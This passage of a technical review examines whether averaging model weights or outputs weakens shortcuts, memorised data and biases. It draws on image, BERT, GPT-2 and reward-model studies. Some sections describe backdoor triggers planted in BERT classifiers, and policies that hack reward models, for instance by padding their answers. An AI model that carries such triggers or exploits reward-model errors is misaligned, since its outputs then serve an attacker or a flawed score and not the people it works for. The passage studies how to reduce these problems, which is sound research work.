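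Two studies swept hyperparameters widely but did not average the resulting models. In one, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, the learning rate had a larger effect in larger networks. On Colored MNIST, a ten-class dataset different from DiWA's two-class ColoredMNIST, the gap between the best and worst learning rates ranged from about 4 points for a fully connected network to 31 for a ResNet-50. Sweeps of large networks may therefore produce much more variation for averaging to use than the small networks in the seed experiments did.

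The other study, *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10 photographs and varied weight decay by a factor of a thousand. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 95 per cent of training images, accuracy on clean photographs peaked at about 58 per cent, at intermediate weight decay. According to the paper, accuracy was lower with weak decay because the networks kept relying on the shortcut, and lower with strong decay because it suppressed learning in general. An average over the whole range would combine good networks with ones that relied on the shortcut and ones that had learned little.

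In the same study, accuracy also depended heavily on exceptions to the shortcut. At one intermediate weight decay, accuracy on clean photographs was 78.2 per cent at a shortcut strength of 0.5 and 58.5 per cent at 0.95. When the shortcut was perfect, with no exceptions, accuracy fell to 10.2 per cent, chance level for ten classes.

These sweeps make it plausible that wide hyperparameter ranges produce the variation that averaging needs, at least when some training images contradict the shortcut. A fair test of whether averaging is the best use of that variation needs more than a comparison with one typical run. If the engineer trains twenty models across many learning rates and their average beats a single model, the average of twenty models trained at one good learning rate with different seeds might do better still. She would have to compare the two averages on images with reshuffled backgrounds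 and measure how strongly each of the forty models follows the background on its own. She would need both measurements to tell whether the wide range had reduced reliance on the shortcut or whether averaging any twenty models would have given the same gain.

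## Experiments with planted shortcuts in language models

In most of the image experiments, all the networks trained on the same shortcut, and their reliance on it varied by chance. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman and colleagues instead chose which shortcut each model would learn and averaged the models' weights. Their study therefore directly tests whether weight averaging weakens features that only some models use.

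### Planting a rule in film reviews

They fine-tuned BERT on SST2, a collection of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each model, they set aside part of the training data, about a fifth the size of the rest. They inserted made-up words into these reviews and replaced the labels according to an artificial rule.

Under the *single token* rule, one made-up word makes a review's label negative and another makes it positive. With the second word inserted, "excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic" is labeled positive. Under the *ordered pair* rule, both words appear and the label depends on which comes first. Under the *token in context* rule, a third made-up word appears with one of the first two, and the label depends on which of those two appears.

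The other reviews kept their true labels, but a quarter of them also received a made-up word at random so that the altered reviews would stand out less. Each model trained for one to three passes through the data, until it labelled more than 95 per cent of held-out altered reviews according to its rule.

Each model was then tested on altered reviews and on reviews with their true labels. Because the rules do not depend on what a review says, a model that relied only on sentiment would score at about chance on the altered reviews.

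### Averaging two models, then six

Zaman and colleagues first interpolated linearly, in small steps, between the weights of two models, one that had learned the ordered pair rule and one that had learned the token in context rule. Halfway along the line, the merged model followed neither rule. Accuracy on the ordinary task held up along the whole line and was sometimes higher than at either end.

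Another experiment tested whether averaging simply destroys anything artificial. Two models both learned the token-in-context rule, and each also learned a second rule of its own. The averaged model largely lost the two separate rules, but its accuracy on the shared rule fell only slightly. This matches the simplified theory, which predicts that a shortcut learned by both models survives averaging.

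They then averaged six models, each with a different rule. The result scored about chance on all six rules and did slightly but significantly better on the ordinary task than the individual models. (In the simplified theory, a feature that one model in six has learned keeps a thirty-sixth of its weight.)

At chance accuracy, the made-up words no longer decide the label, but they could still shift the score a little, as the background did for the half-hidden cow. Zaman and colleagues did not compare weight averaging with output averaging. If outputs were averaged, the five models without a given rule might well outweigh the sixth, so we can't tell how much of the forgetting is specific to averaging weights.

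Two models can pass the same test using different features. Any review that follows the token in context rule also follows the single token rule, so a model trained on the single token rule passes the token in context test too. When Zaman and colleagues merged such a model with one trained on token in context, accuracy on the planted rules dropped partway between them. If some of the engineer's runs recognised grass by its colour and others by its texture, a test that swapped backgrounds would show the same shortcut in all of them, but averaging their weights might still weaken it.

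### One model trained on all the data

Zaman and colleagues also trained a single model on all six modified datasets together. It dropped a few of the rules but kept most. Pooling the data does not weaken these rules, because each still gives the right label wherever it applies.

This result matters more to the engineer than the success of the six-model average. Her twenty runs all train on the same photographs, so each resembles the model trained on the pooled data. The six averaged models had different shortcuts because they had different training data. Zaman and colleagues did not test an average of models trained on the pooled data with different hyperparameters. They also kept training each model until it had learned its shortcut, so the experiment can't show how often a run would miss a shortcut on its own.

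The study therefore supports the claim that weight averaging weakens run-specific features. It provides no evidence that changing the hyperparameters makes a shortcut run-specific.

Zaman and colleagues suggest applying the method to data from different sources, such as product reviews from several platforms, each with its own products and customers. The engineer could do the same if she had several photograph collections with different backgrounds.

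### Social bias in tweets

A second experiment used correlations that occur in real data. PAN16 is a set of tweets labelled with each author's age group and gender. Zaman and colleagues built two training sets from it. In one, men wrote 80 per cent of the positive tweets and women 80 per cent of the negative ones, with age balanced. In the other, young authors wrote 80 per cent of the positive tweets and older authors 80 per cent of the negative ones, with gender balanced. The researchers fine-tuned a BERT model on each set and merged the two models.

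Two metrics measured bias. The *prediction gap* is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts each label, summed over the labels. The *recognition gap* compares how often the model correctly recognises tweets with a given label in each group.

| Bias | Model | Prediction gap | Recognition gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Trained on age-biased data | 0.185 | 0.088 | 87.7% |
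| Age | Trained on both datasets | 0.099 | 0.045 | 89.4% |
| Age | Averaged weights | 0.063 | 0.028 | 87.1% |
| Gender | Trained on gender-biased data | 0.122 | 0.081 | 87.2% |
| Gender | Trained on both datasets | 0.033 | 0.038 | 89.4% |
| Gender | Averaged weights | 0.047 | 0.043 | 86.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in bias of up to 68 per cent, is the fall in the recognition gap for age. The other three reductions are 66, 61 and 47 per cent. The age-biased model has a weight of 0.3 in the table's first average and 0.4 in the second. Zaman and colleagues chose these weights by looking at the bias scores, which requires knowing the age and gender of the people who wrote the texts. The researchers also note that merging brings in some of the other model's bias.

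Training on both datasets gave less gender bias and higher accuracy than averaging the models. Pooling the data weakens the correlation here, because men write 80 per cent of the positive tweets in one dataset and 50 per cent in the other, or 65 per cent overall if the datasets are the same size. Someone who has both datasets may therefore get better results by training one model on them together than by averaging two models.

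### Memorised news articles

In the third experiment, the run-specific feature was memorised text. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were common to all three. They measured memorisation with a ratio that equals 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model gets better at predicting the articles.

Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles and about 1.5 on articles that only the other copies had seen. The average of the three copies scored 0.24 on articles all three had seen and about 0.66 on articles only one had seen. The score on articles only one copy had seen was about 0.48 with two copies and 0.76 with four. Memorisation of these articles therefore faded as the number of copies grew, but even the four-copy average predicted them better than the original GPT-2 did.

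The average also predicted new articles better than the individual copies did, but worse than the original GPT-2, because all the copies had overfitted. An average of four BERT models forgot most of what only one of them had memorised, but it predicted new text slightly worse than any of the four.

### Where the rules sit in the weights

To explain these results, Zaman and colleagues estimated which weights each model uses for the task and which for its rule. They used *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. For weight $j$, it is the average over $N$ examples of a squared gradient:

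$$F_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2.$$

If we scale the values for each model so that they sum to 1, and call them $P_j$ for one model and $Q_j$ for the other, the overlap they report simplifies to

$$\sum_j\sqrt{P_j\,Q_j}.$$

It is 1 if the two models depend on the same weights to the same degree, and 0 if they depend on separate ones. To measure the weights behind a rule, they took 200 reviews, reversed the labels and inserted the made-up words that matched the reversed labels, so that only the rule could predict them.

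For the models with the token in context and ordered pair rules, the overlap was 0.81 for the ordinary task and 0.69 for the two rules. For token in context and single token, it was 0.77 and 0.68. Zaman and colleagues conclude that different weights handle unshared knowledge. The lower overlap for the rules somewhat supports this, but at nearly 0.7 the weights are far from separate, and they tested only two pairs of models. The analysis also doesn't show that the difference in overlap causes the forgetting.

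### Later tests with images and hidden triggers

In *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) repeated the experiment with photographs. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned two copies. In the first copy's training data, half the images had a small coloured patch in one corner. In the second copy's, the patch was grey noise in the opposite corner. Each patch indicated the image's class.

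On test images with the coloured patch, the first copy was right 98.6 per cent of the time and the second 59.4 per cent. Averaging their weights gave a model that scored 65.0 per cent, so about a seventh of the first copy's advantage remained. Accuracy on images without patches stayed near 61 per cent throughout. When both copies had learned the coloured patch, the averaged model scored 96.7 per cent, slightly below both copies. The formal claim by Zaman and colleagues that a merged model scores between the originals therefore does not hold exactly.

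Hess and colleagues also trained one network on the two patches in turn and averaged its weights from the end of each stage. This average scored 79.7 per cent with the coloured patch. Averaging stages of one run therefore removed less of the shortcut than averaging separate runs.

Security researchers have run a similar test with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants to make a model give a chosen answer. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained five BERT models on SST-2, each with a different trigger, and one clean model. The table shows how often each trigger produced the attacker's answer.

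| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with the clean model | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Chosen synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The clean model also sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake, so the last column is roughly the lowest rate we could expect. The six-model average came close to that rate for most triggers, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 93 per cent. Averaging only two models left much more of each trigger's effect, although the merged pair of film-review models had followed neither rule.

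Arora and colleagues also found cases where averaging fails. When they merged a backdoored model trained for nine passes with a clean model trained for three, the merged model still gave the attacker's answer 67.3 per cent of the time. This is a concern for the engineer if her longest runs also rely most on the background.

The choice of clean model mattered too. When Arora and colleagues averaged the model containing the rare-word trigger with a clean model trained on SST-2, the trigger worked 59.3 per cent of the time. When the clean model was instead trained on IMDB, a different set of film reviews, the trigger worked 99.5 per cent of the time. With two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, it worked 13.1 per cent of the time. The trigger was in one model of two in both the SST-2 and IMDB cases, so the fraction of models that have learned a feature is not enough to predict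 how much of it survives.

### Averaging also erases wanted skills

If averaging removes whatever only one model has learned, it should remove useful skills too. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5 separately on seven tasks, such as answering questions and recognising paraphrases, in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025). These models averaged 82.0 per cent on their own tasks, but a single model with their averaged weights scored 65.0 per cent. For eight image tasks, averaging the weights lowered the score from 89.9 to 65.9 per cent.

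Horoi and colleagues also looked at which training images the merged image models forgot. More than half of the forgotten images were among the hardest 30 per cent, which networks tend to memorise late in training. This resembles the forgetting of news articles, but the hard examples were not just noise, since removing the hardest ones before training made the merged models less accurate.

Merging public models produces a milder version of the problem. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) combined up to twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four language models. Only one method reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1 per cent, and that method adds up the changes from fine-tuning instead of averaging them. Several of the other methods produced models that performed much like the original.

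Other merging methods lose less performance. TIES, which discards small changes and changes that conflict between models, reached 77.0 per cent on the T5 tasks when Horoi and colleagues stopped training the specialists early. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes a way to adapt specialists before merging. After this step, a merge of five specialised versions of the language model Llama slightly outperformed the separate specialists on average. These methods aim to keep what each model alone has learned, so they might also preserve a shortcut that plain averaging would weaken.

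The original model's predictions also affect what survives merging. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model on one fact each, using questions the original had answered wrongly. They then merged each copy repeatedly with random sets of the others. A fact was more likely to survive if the original model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as its first choice. The most durable facts survived regardless of which other copies were in the merge. This seems to conflict with the backdoor results, where survival depended heavily on the partner model, but Rahamim and colleagues checked this only for the most durable facts.

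If the same holds for shortcuts, made-up words are an easy case for averaging, because BERT had never seen them and each model had to learn its rule from scratch. Grass is a harder case, as the two-layer example suggested, because a pretrained network can already recognise it. An experiment could test this by planting one rule with made-up words and another with words BERT already knows, then comparing how much of each rule remains after averaging.

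## Hyperparameter sweeps tested on natural distribution shifts

Several groups have done roughly what the engineer plans to do. They trained many models with different hyperparameters, averaged them, and measured the result's accuracy on images unlike the training data. Most of these images differ in natural ways, for example because they are sketches or come from a new place. The groups did not measure reliance on a particular feature.

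### Averaging the weights of a whole sweep

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times. For each run, they randomly chose the learning rate, weight decay, number of training epochs, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a model to give the right class a probability somewhat below 1, which discourages overconfidence.

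They averaged the weights of all 72 models and also tried a *greedy* procedure, which ranks the models by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images and starts with the best one. The procedure then tries adding each of the others to the average in turn, keeping a model only if the averaged network's held-out accuracy does not fall. It kept five of the 72 models.

The five shifted test sets contain newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, household objects in unusual positions and settings, and photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

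| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Averaged weights, all models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Averaged weights, greedy selection | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Averaged outputs, all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Averaged outputs, greedy selection | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The two best single models differed by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted images, so ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of a run's accuracy under distribution shift. All four averaged models beat both single models on the shifted images.

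Wortsman and colleagues repeated the test with 58 fine-tuned copies of ViT-G, a much larger image model, and the greedy procedure kept 14. The averaged network scored 85.02 per cent on the shifted test sets, compared with 84.38 for the single model with the best held-out accuracy. The highest score by any single model was 84.68, only a third of a point below the averaged network, but identifying that model requires testing on the shifted images.

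### How much the varied hyperparameters contribute

An average of several models might beat a single model even if they all share the same hyperparameters. The DomainBed results in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* help separate the effect of averaging from the effect of varying hyperparameters. DomainBed is a benchmark of five image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, clip art and paintings. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain.

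DiWA fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with 20 hyperparameter settings. In the version below, all the runs also started from the same trained final layer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 65.6% |
| Weights averaged over the steps of one run | 67.1% |
| Averaged outputs of 20 runs | 67.2% |
| Averaged weights of 20 runs | 67.6% |
| Averaged weights of 60 runs | 68.0% |

Averaging over the steps of one run, with a single hyperparameter setting, gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 points for the 20 runs. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the data, so they differed in more than their hyperparameters.

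Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared averaging over settings with averaging over seeds at one setting. Their method averages model outputs. They first train up to 100 models in a random search and use a greedy procedure to pick a few that work well together. They then retrain each chosen setting with several seeds and apply the greedy procedure to this larger pool, so the final ensemble's members can differ in their settings, their seeds or both. The comparison ensemble uses only the best setting from the search, with different seeds.

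| Dataset | Network | One model | Four models, seeds only | Four models, settings and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 68.2% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.5% |

Varying the hyperparameters improved scores by 0.2 to 1.6 points over varying the seeds alone. With small LeNets on CIFAR-100, three models with different hyperparameters but the same starting weights scored 43.9 per cent, three with different seeds scored 42.1, and three that could vary in both scored 45.2.

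Those tests were all in-distribution. On CIFAR-10 photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, Wenzel and colleagues found similar mean accuracy for all the ensembles, so the advantage over ensembles that varied only the random seed largely disappeared. For the larger networks, their search varied only regularization strengths and label smoothing, not the learning rate, which had large effects on shortcut use in networks trained from scratch.

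### Wide ranges can make weights impossible to average

These sweeps also showed the trade-off between keeping runs connected and letting them differ. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the directions in which two runs moved from the pretrained weights. Averaging the weights tended to help more when this angle was larger, and varying the learning rate, data augmentation or seed could increase the angle. But runs that move too far apart may no longer be connected.

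DiWA found that, on the DomainBed dataset OfficeHome, averaging more varied models gave a larger improvement over the individual models when the hyperparameter ranges were mild. With extreme ranges, the average sometimes did worse than the individual models. The same happened when the runs began with different final layers.

Runs that train badly can also weaken a weight average. In the version of DiWA where the final layer starts untrained, a single run scored 48.3 per cent on TerraIncognita, a dataset of photographs from wildlife cameras in different places. Averaging the weights of all 20 runs gave only 48.9 per cent, but averaging a greedy selection of them gave 50.5, and averaging the outputs of all 20 gave 51.0. This dataset is probably the closest of the five to the engineer's problem, because each camera has its own background.

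A narrow range has the opposite drawback, since the runs may all make the same errors. In an extreme case from materials science, *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (Lee and Kang, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.998 between the errors of five networks that differed only in their seeds, mostly because of the task itself.

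Averaging outputs does not require connected weights, so the engineer could use any range if she has enough compute to run every model. But the widest range isn't necessarily best. When Wortsman and colleagues paired models from their sweep, averaging outputs beat averaging weights if one of the models was trained with a high learning rate. Pairs trained with moderate learning rates did better under both methods.

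### Choosing runs by in-distribution accuracy

Greedy selection guards against bad runs, but it tests them on data in which the shortcut still works. Suppose a model that uses only the animal's shape is right on 95 per cent of ordinary photographs, because some animals are hard to see, while the engineer's best run also uses the background and is right on 98 per cent. The greedy procedure starts with that run and never allows held-out accuracy to fall, so it cannot return a model that ignores the background, since such a model would score only about 95 per cent.

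The CLIP results fit this concern. Greedy selection raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the shifted images, by 0.7 points for averaged weights and 1.3 points for averaged outputs. But nobody checked whether the selected models relied more on shortcuts, and greedy selection may have favoured some other property that helps only on ImageNet.

A spurious feature can improve accuracy even if the core features contain all the information needed. Khani and Liang (2020) give a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The correct answer is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this example.

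Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, which never varied in training. With $s$, it divides the weight equally and predicts

$$z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2.$$

When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, this is closer to the right answer for every input with nonzero $z_2$. The spurious feature happens to supply part of a core feature that the model did not learn from the training data. In one of their experiments with pairs of handwritten digits, the advantage of using the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

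They found a similar trade-off on CelebA, where networks predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One network received the photograph and a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings, while the other received only the photograph.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
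| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Leaving out the earrings input raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points but lowered overall accuracy by one point. Ranking these two networks by overall accuracy would put the one with the earrings input first.

Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed a separate input for hair colour but kept the one for earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent. If the engineer's averaged model relied less on the background, she would still need to check whether it relied more on something else, such as the lighting.

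Ranking runs by their individual scores can be misleading even when no shortcut is involved. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise land use in satellite photographs. The networks trained with a constant learning rate did worst on their own but best after averaging. Ranjan and colleagues attribute such reversals mainly to mislabelled training examples, whose influence averaging reduces. They recommend choosing settings by the averaged model's performance. When both the validation and test photographs came from a shifted distribution, this rule reduced the error rate by more than five percentage points compared with choosing by individual scores. The engineer could apply the same rule, preferably with some validation photographs of cows on sand.

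### Unequal confidence and the pull of the pretrained model

Label smoothing is one of the hyperparameters in these sweeps, so the runs will differ in confidence. A method called WiSE-FT shows how much this can matter. It averages the weights of only two models, the original CLIP and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues report that the original scored 58.1 per cent on the same five kinds of shifted images, the fine-tuned copy 53.8, and the average of the two 63.0. (They used a different version of CLIP from the one in the 72-model sweep.)

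The fine-tuned copy was badly overconfident on those images. On the photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, it was right 37 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was above 70 per cent. Before averaging, Lin and colleagues' method, BANG, makes the copy less confident by fine-tuning it with label smoothing and with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. The averaged model then scored 64.9 per cent.

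The new copy scored 56.6 per cent on its own, up from 53.8, which might explain part of that gain. To test this, they divided the ordinary fine-tuned copy's weights by a constant before averaging, which reduces its confidence without retraining it. The result nearly matched BANG, so confidence probably accounts for most of the gain.

Calibrating models on ordinary photographs before averaging their outputs may not calibrate them on shifted images. Lin and colleagues found that adjusting the fine-tuned model's confidence on ImageNet did not correct its confidence on the shifted images.

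WiSE-FT suggests another explanation for the success of weight-averaged sweeps. Part of their gain on shifted images could come from staying closer to the pretrained model rather than from weakening features that only some runs learned. If two runs move equally far from the pretrained weights and at right angles to each other, their average is only 71 per cent as far from those weights as either run. Comparing the average with a single run moved part of the way back towards the pretrained weights could test this explanation.

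### Better accuracy without less reliance

When a test set mixes many kinds of change, accuracy can rise without any drop in reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a test set has 900 blurred photographs with the usual backgrounds and 100 clear photographs with misleading ones. A single model gets 600 of the blurred photographs right and none of the clear ones. If the averaged model gets 660 of the blurred photographs right and still none of the clear ones, accuracy rises from 60 to 66 per cent, but the model depends on the background as much as before.

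DomainBed is weak evidence about shortcuts for a similar reason. *OoD-Bench* reports that diversity shift dominates DomainBed's datasets, and theory predicts that averaging will help with this kind of shift.

In the ViT-G experiment, the averaged network beat the single model chosen on held-out data by a statistically significant margin on every test set except ObjectNet, where the averaged network scored 78.52 per cent and the single model 78.20. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints deliberately varied to break the correlations common in other photographs. One dataset is not conclusive, but the gain was uncertain on the test set designed most directly to expose reliance on backgrounds.

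Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT correctly labelled many images that both of its component models had mislabelled, as in the example of the brown dog on grass. On two of the five shifted test sets, these images outnumbered the net gain in correct labels over the better component, so the averaged model must also have mislabelled some images that the better component had labelled correctly. Maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction suggested that the two components used different features and that the averaged model used a wider range of them. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the components' errors cancelling than from the removal of shortcuts.

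### Accuracy in the worst group

Worst-group accuracy is a better test because it focuses on cases where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. The available worst-group results come from models that differ only in random elements of training, such as the seed.

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, trained 20 networks on CelebA to recognise blond hair. About 15 per cent of the people in the dataset are blond, and 6 per cent of those are men. Averaging the networks raised overall accuracy from 92.02 to 94.04 per cent, and accuracy on blond men from 9.44 to 21.80 per cent.

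Ko and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to disagreement between models. On other datasets, their models disagreed far more about the hardest classes than about the easiest, and they conclude that the low accuracy on hard classes does not come from a systematic failure. Disagreement can explain only part of the error on blond men, because an average of 20 networks still misclassified 78 per cent of them, so most of the error was common to the models. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy stopped improving after four or five models, while accuracy on the hardest classes continued to rise with up to 50. An engineer who watched only overall accuracy might therefore stop adding models too early.

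*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that averaging can improve accuracy for two groups but widen the gap between them, because the group that starts with higher accuracy sometimes gains more.

Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou (2024) measured worst-group accuracy on three datasets in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Their CelebA task is again to classify hair colour. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. Their ensembles used a majority vote. The last two columns show the effect of retraining only the final layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

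| Dataset | One model | Ensemble | One model, final layer retrained | Ensemble, final layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.1% | 59.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 32.3% | 37.2% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| CivilComments | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |

Voting raised worst-group accuracy by about five percentage points on the image datasets and hardly at all on the comments. The gain on Waterbirds is uncertain, because Kenfack and colleagues report the same 59.3 per cent for both this ensemble and one made of larger networks, which scored 65.6 per cent individually. If the figure belongs to the larger networks, voting lowered their worst-group accuracy.

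Distillation trains one network to copy the averaged outputs of many models, which avoids having to run them all. On Waterbirds, a smaller distilled network reached a worst-group accuracy of 46.4 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for a network of the same size trained directly on the labels. It was also slightly worse on the other two datasets. A distilled network as large as the original models did almost as well as one of them on Waterbirds, with 63.7 per cent against 65.6.

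Retraining the final layer helped far more than voting on the image datasets. Retraining left the rest of each network unchanged, so the single models must already have detected the features needed to classify the worst group, but their final layers gave too much weight to the shortcut. Voting among models that share this imbalance leaves most of it in place. To correct it by retraining, the engineer would need a small set of photographs in which cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand.

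## Reward models: averaging and the errors all members share

Engineers usually make a reward model, the kind of model that *WARM* averages, by fine-tuning a language model to output a single number $r(x,y)$, the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$, where a person or another AI model preferred $y^+$. Training minimises the average of

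$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A reward model can learn shortcuts from these comparisons just as a classifier can from labelled photographs. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues note that human labellers often rely on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness.

The reward model then guides a second language model, the *policy*. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In *reward hacking*, the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers. The best-known case is making answers longer. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*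 (2025) cites earlier findings that reward scores correlate strongly with length and that answers tend to grow longer after reinforcement learning.

A small remaining reliance on a shortcut can matter more in a reward model than in an image classifier, because a policy changes its answers in response to the reward model, while the classifier's images stay the same. Suppose every hundred words of padding make an answer worse by 0.1 points. Twelve of twenty reward models score this correctly, while the other eight also add a bonus of 0.5 per hundred words. Averaging the outputs reduces the bonus to 0.2, which still exceeds the 0.1 penalty, so the policy learns to pad its answers. If weight averaging squared the share of runs that use the shortcut, as in the simplified theory, the bonus would be 0.08 and padding would lower the score.

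### What WARM tested

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, $4\times10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$, and the dropout rate was 0.05 or 0.1. They kept to this mild range so that the weights would stay connected. The runs also saw the data in different orders and started from different checkpoints of one earlier fine-tuning run, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the hyperparameters.

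They first averaged pairs of models and tested them on summaries written by other language models. The models in one pair were trained with different learning rates. The averages beat the single models by less than one percentage point, with all the plotted accuracies between roughly 75.8 and 76.5 per cent. Averaging weights and averaging outputs gave nearly the same results.

In a second test, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25 per cent of the training pairs, then trained two models with the same hyperparameters. In the main example, the models reproduced roughly 45 to 49 per cent of these wrong labels. Weight averaging reproduced fewer of them than output averaging did. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs and slightly more accurate on shifted data.

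The plots show a small effect on shifted data, although the paper describes weight averaging as far better there. In the main example, accuracies on shifted data all lie between roughly 70.8 and 71.6 per cent. Across all pairs of models and types of data, the difference between the methods ranges from about 6 points in favour of output averaging to about 2 points in favour of weight averaging.

The test supports the claim that weight averaging reduces memorisation, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts such as length. If the swapped pairs were chosen at random, no general rule predicts which labels are wrong, so each run has to memorise them individually and may do so differently. A preference for long summaries, however, is a general rule, so every run can learn it from the same data.

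### Training a policy against the averaged model

Ramé and colleagues then used the reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, not used in that training, scored the policy's summaries. The scores rose at first and later collapsed, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging the weights of more reward models delayed the collapse and generally gave higher scores.

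In the main comparison, one policy trained for 3,500 steps against the averaged weights of six reward models, and another trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. The first policy's summaries beat the second's 79.4 per cent of the time. The researchers added reward models to the average in order of accuracy on the shifted data, most accurate first. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the last four were less accurate.

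This is a large practical gain, but it doesn't show that the policy exploited length less. The language model that judged the summaries, PaLM-L, had also supplied the preferences for training the reward models. If PaLM-L favours long summaries, every reward model could learn that preference, and PaLM-L would then favour long summaries again in the final comparison. The experiment also didn't test an average of six models trained with identical hyperparameters, and it tested output averaging with only two models.

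A more direct test would use pairs in which the shortcut leads to the wrong choice. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a set from human votes. In each pair, the person preferred the shorter answer, and the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. Accuracy on these pairs is a kind of worst-group accuracy for length and formatting. *WARM* reports no comparable measurement.

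Ramé and colleagues expect that if every reward model relies mainly on length, the average will too. They suggest that other methods, such as invariance penalties or retraining the last layer, may then be necessary.

### Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much it matters where the differences between reward models come from. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same in-distribution accuracy. For the largest models, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

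When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 43 per cent of the time if they came from the same pretrained model and 26 per cent if they did not. Reward models with the same pretraining also overrated one another's choices more than those with different pretraining did. This suggests that much of a reward model's error is already present before fine-tuning.

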